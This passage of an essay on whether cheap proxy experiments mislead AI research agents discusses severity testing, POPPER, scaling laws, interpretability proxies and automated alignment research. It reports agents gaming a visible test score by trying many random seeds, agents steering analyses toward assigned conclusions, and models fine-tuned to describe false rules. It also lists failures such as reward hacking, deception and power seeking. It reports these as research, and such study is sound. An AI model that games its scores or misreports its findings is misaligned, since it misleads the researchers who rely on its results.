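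A claim can also be false in more than one way. Mayo borrows an example from three critics, who compare the hypothesis that 90% of swans are white with the hypothesis that all swans are black. One white swan refutes the second hypothesis, so the first looks infinitely better. Yet the sighting does almost nothing to rule out that 30% of swans are white. The overnight agent would make the same mistake if it compared its claim only with the possibility that the feature does nothing, and ignored the possibility that more hedging had fooled the grader.

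### Adversarial experiments

Fa and Culjak (2026) apply the demand for hard tests to research agents in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*. When a programming agent makes a mistake, the program often crashes or fails its tests, so each attempt rules something out. But an agent analysing a fixed dataset can keep changing the sample, the model and the statistical test until it gets a convincing result, and nothing in the data necessarily prevents this.

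To demonstrate this, they gave two agents the same American health survey from 2017–2018. They told one to find that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend. The first agent reported that each additional 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068, p = 0.0006). The second reported no association (p = 0.855).

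The two results conflict less than they seem to. When converted to the same 10 nanomoles, the second agent's interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, so it includes the first agent's estimate. The second agent had found an analysis too imprecise to detect an effect of that size, which made its goal of finding nothing easy to meet. The demonstration used only one pair of agents, each told what to find, so it shows that agents can do this but not how often they would do it unprompted.

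Fa and Culjak propose that no result should count as complete until it comes with the best available attempt to refute it. Researchers often skipped such attempts because they took time, but an agent can now produce them about as easily as the original analysis. Journals could ask reviewers to set their own agents against a paper's main claim. Fa and Culjak would treat an agent's output as a hypothesis until someone has tested it with an experiment.

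They are mainly concerned with fields such as medicine, where an agent at a keyboard can't run the experiment. The overnight agent was able to run experiments, and could have switched off a few randomly chosen features as well, to see whether false answers fell just as much, or counted how often the model hedged.

### POPPER

Fa and Culjak cite a system called POPPER as evidence that agents can already do much of this testing. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, named it after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should try to refute hypotheses.

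One of their examples is the hypothesis that a gene called ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signal. The null hypothesis is that it doesn't. A language-model agent looks for something that should hold if the null is true, for example that the gene's activity is unrelated to the activity of genes in the interleukin-2 pathway. Another model checks whether this prediction follows from the null. Another agent then tests the prediction on existing data and returns a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if there is no such relation.

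POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value, which it can combine with others by multiplication:

e = κ × p^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1

It declares the hypothesis supported once the product reaches 1/α, where α is the rate of false positives it may tolerate. For α = 0.1 the threshold is 10. The figures for ZAP70 correspond to a κ of 0.5:

| Test | p-value | Product of e-values |
|---|---|---|
| Physical interactions between proteins | 1.0 | 0.5 |
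| Gene activity across tissues | 0.0088 | 2.67 |
| Variants that affect the gene's activity | no result | – |
| Rare variants and immune traits | 0.00047 | 30.78 |

The final product implies that POPPER treated the test without a result as another p-value of 1, which halves the total.

If the null is true, each e-value averages at most 1, so the product behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 has at most a 10% chance of ever reaching $10, no matter how they decide when to stop. POPPER can therefore check its results after each test and decide whether to run another without exceeding its error rate. This holds only if every tested statement follows from the null, the agent chooses each test before seeing its data, and the decision to stop depends only on the results so far.

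Huang and colleagues measured POPPER's false positives by shuffling columns in real datasets, so that any remaining relation was accidental. With the limit set at 10%, the false-positive rates on three benchmarks were 10.3%, 8.2% and 8.5%, and POPPER detected between 58% and 64% of the true hypotheses. Nine computational biologists had similar error rates on one benchmark, but POPPER was nearly ten times as fast. When POPPER ran on Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller language model, its false-positive rate on one benchmark was 78%.

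When Huang and colleagues removed the model that checks relevance, false positives rose to 13.4%, 34.0% and 30.0%. A swap can cause the same kind of failure. Suppose an agent used POPPER on the overnight claim and tested the statement that the small model shows no effect. In the worked example, that statement doesn't follow from the null, because the small model shows the effect in 30% of cases where the claim is false. With enough data, the product would pass the threshold in nearly all of those cases, so the false-positive rate would approach 30% or more. POPPER's mathematics controls for chance in the data, but a language model has to judge whether the proxy bears on the claim. In a sample of 90 tests, that model rated 85% as strongly relevant, while people passed 77%.

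POPPER also tests the null hypothesis and counts each rejection as support for the hypothesis, whereas Fa and Culjak want agents to try to refute the claim itself. They also note that POPPER has so far analysed only existing databases.

### The dispute over the likelihood principle

Many statisticians object to severity because it depends on results that did not happen. They accept the likelihood principle, which holds that all the evidence the observed data provide about competing hypotheses lies in how probable each hypothesis makes those data. On this principle, what an experimenter intended to do but did not do makes no difference to the evidence.

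*Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (Bjørnstad, 2014) compares an experiment that counts the successes in 12 trials with one that counts the trials needed to reach 3 successes. Suppose two agents each check 12 answers and find 3 false, including the twelfth. The first had planned to check 12 answers, and the second to stop at the third false one. If the true rate of false answers is p, the probability of the result is 220p³(1 − p)⁹ for the first agent and 55p³(1 − p)⁹ for the second. The constants 220 and 55 cancel in any likelihood ratio, so both agents have the same evidence about p.

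An error statistician, who judges evidence by how often a method would mislead, sees a difference between the two plans. If the true rate were 50%, the chance of a result at least this low would be 7.3% under the first plan and 3.3% under the second. At the usual 5% level, only the second agent can report that the rate is below 50%.

Supporters of the likelihood principle find it odd that identical results should mean different things depending on what the researcher planned. The statistician Richard Royall, whom Mayo quotes, agrees that the risk of misleading evidence matters when planning a study, but denies that it matters when interpreting the results. Mayo replies that a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result looks significant is certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually, yet the likelihood ratio does not depend on the stopping rule.

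Likelihood ratios do offer some protection. If the researcher fixes two exact hypotheses in advance and one of them is true, the chance of getting a ratio of 20 or more for the false one is at most 1 in 20. POPPER's threshold uses the same kind of bound. But Mayo points out that the bound fails if the researcher picks the hypothesis to fit the data. Someone who searches a failed trial for a group of patients who did well can always find a hypothesis with a high ratio. A Bayesian might give that hypothesis a low prior, but Mayo objects to the test itself, however plausible the hypothesis is.

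Statisticians also disagree about whether the principle follows from assumptions they share. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum argued that it follows from two other principles, sufficiency and conditionality. Mayo's *On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle* (2013) disputes the proof, and a second *Discussion of "On the Birnbaum Argument for the Strong Likelihood Principle"* (2014) replies that she has confused Birnbaum's conditionality principle with a different one.

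Popper's own measure of severity is closer to the likelihood side, according to Rubin. It divides the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis and background knowledge by its probability given background knowledge alone. It doesn't depend on how the researcher chose the hypothesis or the evidence. Popper relied on other scientists to criticise a biased choice, which assumes they have time to examine it.

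The two sides mostly agree about an agent that tries several proxies, such as the one that runs five and reports one positive result. Once the likelihood side counts all five runs as data, the likelihood ratio for at least one positive is about 1.18, as calculated earlier. For the error statistician, severity drops from 69% to 16%, because if the claim were false, the agent would get no positive results only 0.69⁵, or 16%, of the time. Both conclude that the report is nearly worthless as evidence and would need the other four results to conclude more.

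Neither side has to reject every search. Mayo's *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* (2026) gives the example of police who search a whole DNA database for a match. If an innocent person has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching, a search of a million innocent people produces a false match about one time in a thousand. A match is therefore strong evidence, even though the police began without a suspect.

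The two theories disagree again if the agent stopped after the first proxy was positive and never did the other four runs, but would have tried them after a negative result. On the likelihood view, the evidence is one positive result with a ratio of 2.24. An error statistician who counts any eventual positive as a pass still puts the severity at 16%, because 84% of such searches would find a positive even if the claim were false. This difference matters in philosophy, and perhaps to someone designing an agent. But if a report omits four completed runs, the reader has the same complaint on either theory.

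### Five questions that divide the three views

The argument for economy, the demand for validation and the concern with procedure lead to different advice for the overnight agent. The best advice depends largely on five factual questions.

1. Do small training runs predict large ones? If the best option at small scale usually stays the best, agents can screen ideas cheaply and lose little. If that depends on the kind of idea, researchers have to validate each kind separately. An agent that limits its claim to the sizes it tested avoids a false report in both cases, but may leave the real question open.
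2. Do cheap interpretability measurements show what a model's parts do? If gradient estimates closely match the effect of switching a feature off, the overnight agent saved money at little cost. If they often differ, then even a fully declared estimate says little about the feature's effect until someone has compared the two methods.
3. Do agents choose informative cheap experiments? The argument for economy needs agents that choose well when nobody has given them a score to improve. Those who care about severity want to know, more specifically, whether agents choose tests that a false claim would fail.
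4. Do agents report what they changed? If they nearly always do, readers can discount weak evidence for themselves. If they often don't, even a good validation record is of limited use, because readers won't know which proxy the agent used.
5. Can checks restore the lost evidence at a lower price? If a plan, a complete log and an attempt at refutation recover most of it cheaply, better procedure may be enough. If only the target experiment will do, the swap has merely postponed the $10,000 bill.

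## Do small training runs predict large ones?

The overnight agent studied a 2-billion-parameter model to answer a question about a 70-billion-parameter one. How much evidence it lost by doing so depends largely on how often small runs favour the wrong option, which varies with the kind of prediction.

### Choosing between datasets

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Nguyen et al., 2025) tested how often small training runs pick the better of two training datasets. The team trained 1,050 language models, using 25 datasets, 14 model sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, and three random seeds. They identified the better dataset in each of the 300 possible pairs by comparing the billion-parameter models' average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks.

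Comparing models with 150 million parameters identified the dataset that was better for billion-parameter models in about 80% of pairs. Training each small model takes about 2% of the computation of training a billion-parameter model, because training data grew in proportion to model size. Dataset A scores higher in the small runs with probability 0.80 if it is better and 0.20 if dataset B is better. A higher score for A therefore has a likelihood ratio of 4, which raises a 50% prior that A is better to 80%. The 80% accuracy is an average over easy and hard pairs. On most benchmarks, the scores of billion-parameter models that differed only in their random seed had a standard deviation of up to 2 percentage points for some datasets, so some of the pairs that the small models got wrong may have had no clear winner.

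How well small runs predicted large ones depended heavily on the benchmark. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small runs gave useful guidance with 100,000 times less computation than the large ones. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, the only predictions better than chance came from partly trained versions of the billion-parameter models themselves.

Magnusson and colleagues also scored the small models by the probabilities they gave to the answers, which improved predictions on several benchmarks. Accuracy counts only whether a model ranks the correct answer first, so it doesn't change if better data raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 20% while a wrong answer stays at 30%. With these probability measures, runs using 0.01% of the large models' computation could predict more than 80% of choices on several benchmarks, including two programming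 tests.

*DataDecide* used the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this seemingly fair comparison can favour the wrong dataset, because developers tune a large model's settings to the data they have chosen. In one of their tests, slightly increasing the learning rate reversed the ranking of a well-known dataset and a version of it with more duplicates removed.

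A simplified picture of one training step shows how this can happen. If η is the learning rate, the step changes the model's error on new text by about

−ηa + ½η²b

Here a measures how well the training data push the model in the direction that reduces this error, and b measures how much a large step overshoots. In an invented example, dataset A has a = 1.0 and b = 4, and dataset B has a = 0.9 and b = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A reduces the error by 0.0098 and B by 0.0089. At a rate of 0.2, A reduces it by 0.12 and B by 0.14, so the ranking reverses.

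At very low learning rates the overshoot hardly matters, and Wang and colleagues found that datasets then rank in much the same order on small and large models. They tested 23 datasets and tuned the larger models separately for each. With standard learning rates, the rank correlation between the small and large models was below 0.75. With rates below 0.0001, it rose above 0.92 for all three small models. Training this slowly is a poor way to build a model, but it makes the small model better at predicting how datasets will rank on the tuned large one. The experiments included models of up to a billion parameters and covered only training that passes through the data once.

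A small training run can rank options in roughly the right order and still mispredict the size of the differences between them. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) compares selections of data for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, and reports scores for five selections on a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a 7-billion-parameter one. No selection moved more than two places in the ranking between the two models. But the selection that scored highest on the small model beat another by 5.9 points there and by only 0.14 points on the larger model. An agent that reported 5.9 points as the expected benefit would have chosen the better of the two selections but badly overstated the gain.

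### Predicting a score with scaling laws

To predict how well a large model will do, researchers usually fit a scaling law to several smaller ones. The most common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text. N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the irreducible error, which would remain however large N and D became. Researchers estimate E, A, B, α and β from small runs, then plug in the planned model's N and D. If α is 0.3, for example, doubling N multiplies the second term by 0.81, so each doubling helps less than the last.

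Small mistakes in the estimates can become large ones when researchers extrapolate. Consider two invented laws that depend only on computation C, measured in units of the smallest run:

| Computation | 2.0 + 1.5/C^0.100 | 1.5 + 2.0/C^0.070 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| 10 | 3.19 | 3.20 |
| 100 | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.38 | 2.26 |

The two laws are hard to tell apart using runs between 1 and 100 units, but their predictions differ by 0.12 at a million units. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in real models. They fitted the law repeatedly to separate samples of runs with 4 to 34 million parameters. The fits agreed near those sizes but diverged at larger ones, mainly because the estimates of the irreducible error varied widely.

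Such mistakes have been expensive. An influential 2020 study concluded that developers should increase model size much faster than the amount of training data, and several well-known models were then trained on too little data for their size. A 2022 study found that the two should grow at the same rate. Later work traced the disagreement to details that matter most in small models, such as how the researchers counted parameters and tuned the settings.

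Lourie, Cho and colleagues argue that tuning is by far the most important of these. When they tried only 4 combinations of settings at each size, they could see no scaling law. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 the scaling law accurately predicted the loss of a 268-million-parameter model, about eight times larger than any used to fit it. Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A random search would need about thirteen attempts to find a good setting at the smaller size and four at the larger.

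An agent that trains each option once with default settings may therefore be comparing how well the defaults suit each option. Choosing where to spend the budget is also difficult. In *SLDBench v2*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) let agents buy training runs and use them to derive a scaling law. On average, the agents spent between 8% and 44% of what all the runs would have cost. Some predicted well, but because the agents preferred cheap runs, they could miss conditions they needed for extrapolation.

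A scaling law may not help a team that only wants to choose between options. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight ways of fitting one, and none chose datasets better than ranking them by results at a single small model size, given the same amount of compute.

Loss is also only a proxy for what people want from a model. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that on 18 of them (39%), scores improved predictably as loss fell. On the others, scores rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, showed no trend, were too noisy to extrapolate, or got worse as loss fell.

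The pattern could also change with the experimental set-up. On a test of common-sense reasoning, one group's models showed a smooth trend and another's showed an irregular one, although the groups used some of the same training data. In another case, measuring loss on program code instead of web text changed which of two training datasets seemed better. Lourie, Hu and Cho acknowledge that better techniques may make more tasks predictable.

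Their results are compatible with the later ones. Lourie, Cho and colleagues rely on evidence that models trained on the same data have similar abilities when their loss is equal, so they recommend loss as a proxy for comparing model designs but not datasets. As an example, they revisited where in a transformer to put the layers that keep its internal signals at a steady size. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on placing these layers before each main computation instead of after it.

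The new experiments used about as much compute as a handful of billion-parameter runs and also supported the accepted design, which was easier to tune and had lower loss for the compute used at the sizes tested. But when the team fitted a separate irreducible error for each design, the extrapolated laws predicted that the rejected design would eventually do better as scale increased. The team sensibly gave more weight to the results near its data, but it already knew the accepted answer, which a team with a new question would not.

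### Carrying settings from a small model to a large one

Developers can't afford to train their largest model hundreds of times to choose a learning rate. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) introduced μTransfer, a method in which developers tune a small model and use its settings directly in the large one. It works only if both models use a scheme called the maximal update parametrization.

The scheme corrects for an effect of width, the number of units in each layer. A unit adds signals from n inputs. With Adam, a common optimizer, one training step changes each of the n weights by roughly the learning rate η, so the total can change by about n × η. In a layer 16 times as wide, the same learning rate can change the total 16 times as much and make training unstable. The scheme therefore divides the learning rate of the inner layers by 16 and adjusts other quantities, such as the starting weights.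 Each step then has about the same effect at either width, so a good setting for the narrow model should also be good for the wide one.

*Tensor Programs V* tested this on translation, language-model pretraining and image classification. The theory makes the small model a more reliable proxy because it lets researchers correct for what would have changed with width before training the large model. It also shows where the proxy may fail, because it does not cover changes in the training data. Guo and colleagues' agent had no such theory and had to learn from examples how the best learning rate falls as models grow.

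### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an agent improve nanochat, a small language-model project, for two days. The agent changed the training code, trained a model for at most five minutes and kept the change if the loss fell. The agent ran 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). Karpathy then applied all 20 to a larger model.

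Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* reports that the agent worked on a 12-layer model, and that its changes, applied to a 24-layer model, cut the time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some of the changes corrected oversights, such as a missing multiplier that had left the model's attention spread too widely. Others adjusted the optimizer or the starting values. Karpathy later reported that a second round, in which the agent also borrowed ideas from a similar project, brought the time down to 1.65 hours.

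Testing the changes on the larger model guarded against luck as well as poor transfer. Someone who tries 700 changes and keeps those that lower the loss will probably keep a few that only looked good by chance, and these are unlikely to help again in a new model. Schmid writes that all the improvements transferred, but the 11% is a total for the whole set, which could include a few changes that did nothing or slightly hurt. The larger model was still small, and Schmid notes that this was not a controlled study. The evaluation organisation METR (2026) lists the result among anecdotes.

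A design change that works across different types of data may not work across model sizes. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) reports that all 41 of an agent's design changes carried over between types of data, including molecules, proteins and ordinary text. All the models had around 8.6 million parameters, so the result doesn't show whether the changes would help a larger model.

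Improvements may also be harder to find in a more demanding setting. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026), an agent designed image classifiers, and 32% of its ideas worked on the CIFAR-100 dataset. When its human supervisors moved it to the much larger ImageNet dataset, with models of the same size, two of its 18 ideas worked. The better one raised the score from 77.65% to 77.91%. The agent may have found the easy improvements in earlier rounds, so the lower success rate doesn't by itself show that improvements transfer poorly.

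### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 a problem from AI safety. People may one day have to train AI systems more capable than themselves, so researchers study an easier version in which a weak model supplies the training labels for a strong one. The aim is to make the strong model perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is

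performance gap recovered = (result − weak model) / (strong model with correct labels − weak model)

If the weak model were right 60% of the time and the strong model trained on correct labels were right 80% of the time, a result of 70% would score 0.5.

The weak model had 0.5 billion parameters and the strong one had 4 billion, so each training run took less than two hours. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods for judging which of two chat replies people prefer, and reached a score of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000.

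Both scores come from test data outside the training set, but the agents could submit as many solutions as they liked and see each score. This made the test data part of their search, and some agents exploited this by trying many random seeds and keeping the best. Wen and colleagues therefore applied two of the agents' methods to new tasks, adjusting only the settings. The best method worked for checking both mathematics and computer code. The other worked for mathematics but failed on code, where the strong model's guesses it depended on were much less accurate.

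They also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. This method had scored 0.78 on the small models and was not the one that scored 0.97. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The method corrects labels partly by using the strong model's own preferences between replies, and on the production data those preferences were too weak to help. Wen and colleagues suspect a better way of asking the model for its preferences would have worked, but they hadn't tried one.

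The test showed that a high score on small models was poor evidence of a benefit in production. It can't show that size caused the failure, because the model, the data and the training system all changed at once. Good ideas can also fail on small models. Approaches based on reinforcement learning, or on showing the model examples in its prompt, mostly failed in the experiments, but Wen and colleagues think they might work in more capable models.

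### Anthropic's study of ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents a wider range of problems and tested more of the results on larger models. For each of ten kinds of bad behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed training methods to reduce it in a model with about 2 to 7 billion parameters. Each attempt had about 30 minutes of training on one H200, a high-end graphics processor. The agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours, shared their findings and typically tried more than 150 methods.

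They tried to raise the model's scores on three to five benchmarks at once. For each benchmark, the evaluators calculated the fraction of the gap between the original score and a perfect score that training had closed. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method also had to pass tests of general ability, although these could miss a drop of around ten points.

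| Failure | Gap closed | Size of the larger test model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (exploiting a stand-in for the user's goal) | 96% | 2 times |
| Deception | 82% | 4.5 times |
| Prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in data) | 79% | 2 times |
| Jailbreaks (helping with disguised harmful requests) | 67% | 1.8 times |
| Social bias | 60% | 2 times |
| Privacy violation | 57% | 3.7 times |
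| Power seeking | 41% | 4.7 times |
| Hallucination (claims that a given source doesn't support) | 40% | 2.7 times |
| Concealing uncertainty | 39% | 2 times |
| Sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) | 26% | 2 times |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents. The top-scoring method improved on the original model on that benchmark in all ten cases. They then took the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmark and used it to train the larger model, which also improved in all ten cases. They also ran behavioural audits, in which another model invents new situations and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over up to five turns of conversation. The trained models, small and large, behaved better than the originals in almost every comparison.

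This is good evidence that a helpful method stays helpful on models up to 4.7 times the size, sometimes from a different family. But every comparison was with the untrained model, so the evidence doesn't show that the best method on the small model was also the best on the large one. Using several benchmarks seems to have mattered, since the result did not generalise when the agents worked on only one.

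For comparison with the agents, 28 researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception the agents closed 85% of the gap on average over several runs, while the ideas of six researchers closed 20%. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference. But the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, and each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflated it somewhat. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison. The result does support the argument for using small models, since no team could afford so many attempts with a large model.

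The study also had Claude Sonnet 5 work for about 60 hours on a production-grade model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. This raised the model's score in the behavioural audits to 65%, close to the released model's 72%. The agent trained the large model directly, so the experiment doesn't test whether findings from small models transfer. Only the weak-to-strong study took a finding from small models to production, and it found no measurable benefit.

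### Predicting how changes combine

A large training run usually differs from a small one in other settings besides size, and an improvement may depend on those settings. *WhatWorkedBench* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can predict such effects. Each task is a small program with four or six options that an agent can switch on or off. The agent reads the code, measures the scores of a limited number of combinations and predicts the score of every combination.

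In one task, a search program ranks documents by how often they contain the search words. Counting each word only once per document improved the score by 0.160 with the other settings at their defaults. When another option was already reducing the influence of repeated words, the same change lowered the score by 0.084. Reversals in which both effects exceeded 5% of the range of scores occurred in 24 of the 36 tasks.

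A method can find the best combination without estimating all of these effects accurately. A simple statistical method found it in 15 of 22 cases, but in 13 of those 15 its estimate of at least one effect was off by more than 10% of the range. An agent could likewise find a good configuration but give a wrong explanation of why it works, and someone who relied on that explanation in a new setting could make the program worse.

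The agents had some understanding of the programs. An agent can learn from the code, for instance, that one option has no effect when another is off. With eight purchased measurements and two free ones out of 16 combinations, DeepSeek Flash predicted the effects of the settings better than a standard statistical method using the same measurements. It was ahead by 0.147 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 means that the errors are at least as large as the effects. DeepSeek Pro was ahead by 0.063 when it submitted an answer, but it failed to submit one answer in 12, which cancelled the advantage. On six new tasks, Flash was ahead by 0.149 and Pro by 0.074. These programs run in moments on an ordinary processor, so the results are about predicting new combinations of settings, not larger models.

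### When a small run is a good guide

Small runs are most useful for comparing two options, because anything that affects both equally cancels out. These effects don't cancel out when a small run is used to predict a large model's score. Even a comparison needs settings that suit each option. It is also safer to carry several leading candidates to the next size than to keep only the winner. Successive halving is based on this principle, and the evidence from datasets supports it.

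Predictions are also safer when the gap in size is smaller, although there is no fixed limit. The agents' methods held up in models at most 4.7 times larger, while some comparisons between datasets held across a ten-thousandfold difference in computation. A theory of what changes with size can justify a larger gap, as it does for learning rates.

Small runs are least useful for testing ideas that need an ability only larger models have. These runs will fail to show many real effects, so a negative result is weak evidence against the idea. According to Josephson's figures, the transformer was one such idea.

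*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out that only larger experiments can confirm that a result transfers. The evidence therefore supports screening with small runs where a similar comparison has held up before, and favours validation with larger runs when the change is of a new kind or the team needs to know the size of the benefit.

The overnight agent at least asked a comparative question, whether false answers are less common with the feature off than on. But its target model was 35 times larger, and it had no theory connecting a feature in one model with a similar-looking feature in another. Before paying for the full experiment, the team could repeat the comparison in models with 7 and 14 billion parameters to see whether the effect shrinks or reverses as models grow.

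## Do cheap interpretability measurements show what a model's parts do?

The overnight agent estimated its feature's effect from gradients instead of switching the feature off. Interpretability researchers often make similar swaps because a large model has too many parts to intervene on each one. Some of these substitutes track a part's effects fairly well, while others mostly reflect the text given to the model.

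### Probes and information the model doesn't use

As a language model reads, each layer represents every word fragment as a long list of numbers, its activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property from those numbers. In the simplest kind, the predicted probability is

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples. This takes one pass of the model over each example and very little computation afterwards.

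An accurate probe shows that the activations contain a piece of information, but the later layers may not use it. Suppose a model reads a description of a car and decides whether to buy it based only on the price. If the description mentions the colour, a probe can probably read the colour from the activations, but erasing that information would not change the model's decisions.

Suppose a probe succeeds for 95% of the properties a model uses and 80% of those it ignores. A success then favours the claim that the model uses the property by a likelihood ratio of only 1.19. A failure has a ratio of 0.25 (0.05/0.20), so this probe is better at rejecting the claim than confirming it. Even a failure isn't conclusive, since the model may store the information in a form that a simple probe can't read.

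If the team only wants to flag false answers, a probe that flags them reliably is enough, whether or not the model uses the same information. The probe becomes a proxy when someone treats it as evidence about what causes the model's answers.

### Estimating an intervention from a gradient

A common way to test a part's effect directly is activation patching, which replaces the part's activation with one from a different input. In one well-studied task, a model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". To test one attention head, a component that moves information between words, a researcher can proceed as follows:

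1. Run the model on the sentence and record how strongly it prefers "Mary" to "John".
2. Run it on a version in which Mary gives the drink, so that the answer is "John", and store the head's output.
3. Run the first sentence again with the stored output in place of the head's own, and record how much the preference changes.

GPT-2 Small, an old and small language model, has 144 attention heads, so the third step takes 144 runs for each pair of sentences. Attribution patching estimates all 144 effects from one run on each sentence and a single backward pass, the calculation that produces gradients. For each head,

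change in L ≈ (a′ − a) · ∂L/∂a

where L is the preference for "Mary", a is the head's output on the first sentence and a′ is its output on the second. The gradient ∂L/∂a is L's rate of change on the first sentence, and the formula assumes that this rate stays the same all the way to a′.

A gradient can give a very wrong estimate of the effect of a large change in input. If an output follows the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), moving its input from 6 to −6 lowers the output from 0.998 to 0.002. The gradient at 6 predicts hardly any change because the curve is almost flat there.

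| Method | Change in output |
|---|---|
| Gradient at the starting point, x = 6 | −0.03 |
| Gradient at the midpoint, x = 0 | −3.00 |
| Average of six gradients, at x = 5, 3, 1, −1, −3 and −5 | −0.994 |
| Actual change | −0.995 |

The first estimate misses an effect that almost completely reverses the output, and the second is three times larger than any possible change. Averaging gradients along the path solves the problem here, but takes six times as much gradient computation. Averaging the first estimate over more prompts of the same kind would not help, because the error comes from the shape of the curve.

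Attention heads have a similar problem. The function that distributes a head's attention also flattens out, so the gradient can be tiny when the head attends almost entirely to one word. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published a corrected method, AtP*, which recalculates the distribution of attention after the change and uses gradients only for the steps that follow.

AtP* also addresses cancellation. A head might raise the output by 1.0 through one route and lower it by 0.8 through another, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overestimates the decrease as 1.0, the two estimates cancel and the head appears to have no effect. AtP* repeats the calculation several times, each time blocking the gradient through a different layer, so that the two routes don't cancel in every estimate. A later method, relevance patching, replaces the gradient with rules for dividing the output among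 the parts that produced it.

The gradient saves computation only when there are several parts to test. A backward pass takes roughly as much computation as two ordinary runs. For one feature, 50 prompts and a single predicted word, the gradient takes about as much as 150 runs, whereas comparing the model's output with the feature on and off takes 100. The gradient takes less computation once there are three or more features. The overnight agent had only one, so it gave up the intervention without saving computation.

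It also had to change the quantity it measured, because a gradient requires an output that varies smoothly, and a whole answer is either false or not. An agent in this position has to choose a substitute, such as the probability of one particular false answer.

Interventions can mislead too. When one part of a model stops working, other parts may compensate, which hides what it normally does. A large change can also push the model into a state it would never reach by itself. But the team's claim is about switching the feature off, so these problems apply to the claim as well as the test.

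### Pando, where the right answer is known

Researchers can check an interpretability measurement more easily if they know what the model's decisions depend on. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a 2-billion-parameter model, each to follow its own known rule. Each copy reads ten facts, for example about a car, and answers yes or no based on one to four of them.

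A language model tried to infer each rule from ten of the copy's answers, sometimes with one interpretability tool's output for those cases. A second language model then used the inferred rule to predict the copy's answers in 90 new cases. The table gives results for copies that were not trained to explain themselves. The last column combines the share of named facts that were correct with the share of correct facts that were named.

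| Help besides the ten answers | Correct predictions | Score for naming the right facts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 60.2% |

The logit lens, circuit tracing and sparse autoencoder features all look inside the model, but none of them helped. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped there. Circuit tracing maps how internal features influence one another. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into simpler pieces.

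Zhong and colleagues looked for the reason in the importance scores that some of the tools gave to each fact in the car-buying models. Whether a fact belonged to the rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in its score with relevance patching, 19% with plain gradients and 2% with the logit lens. With the logit lens, 47% of the variation depended on which fact was being scored. The logit lens therefore has much the same weakness as a probe, since it mostly reflects the information the model was given, not the information it uses to decide.

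Asking a model for its reasons takes less effort than looking inside it. When copies of the model were trained to explain their rule truthfully, predictions based on their explanations were correct 81.8% of the time, more often than with any internal tool. When copies were trained to describe a false rule, the figure was 73.1%, slightly worse than with no help. Relevance patching scored about 79% in both cases. An agent should therefore rely on a model's own explanation only if it has some reason to trust it, which an auditor often lacks.

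The gains from gradients are modest, and they shrink when the rules get harder. With rules that used four facts, every method's predictions were 57% to 61% correct, although gradients still helped identify the right facts. Gradients also suit yes-or-no answers much better than the long conversations in the team's study.

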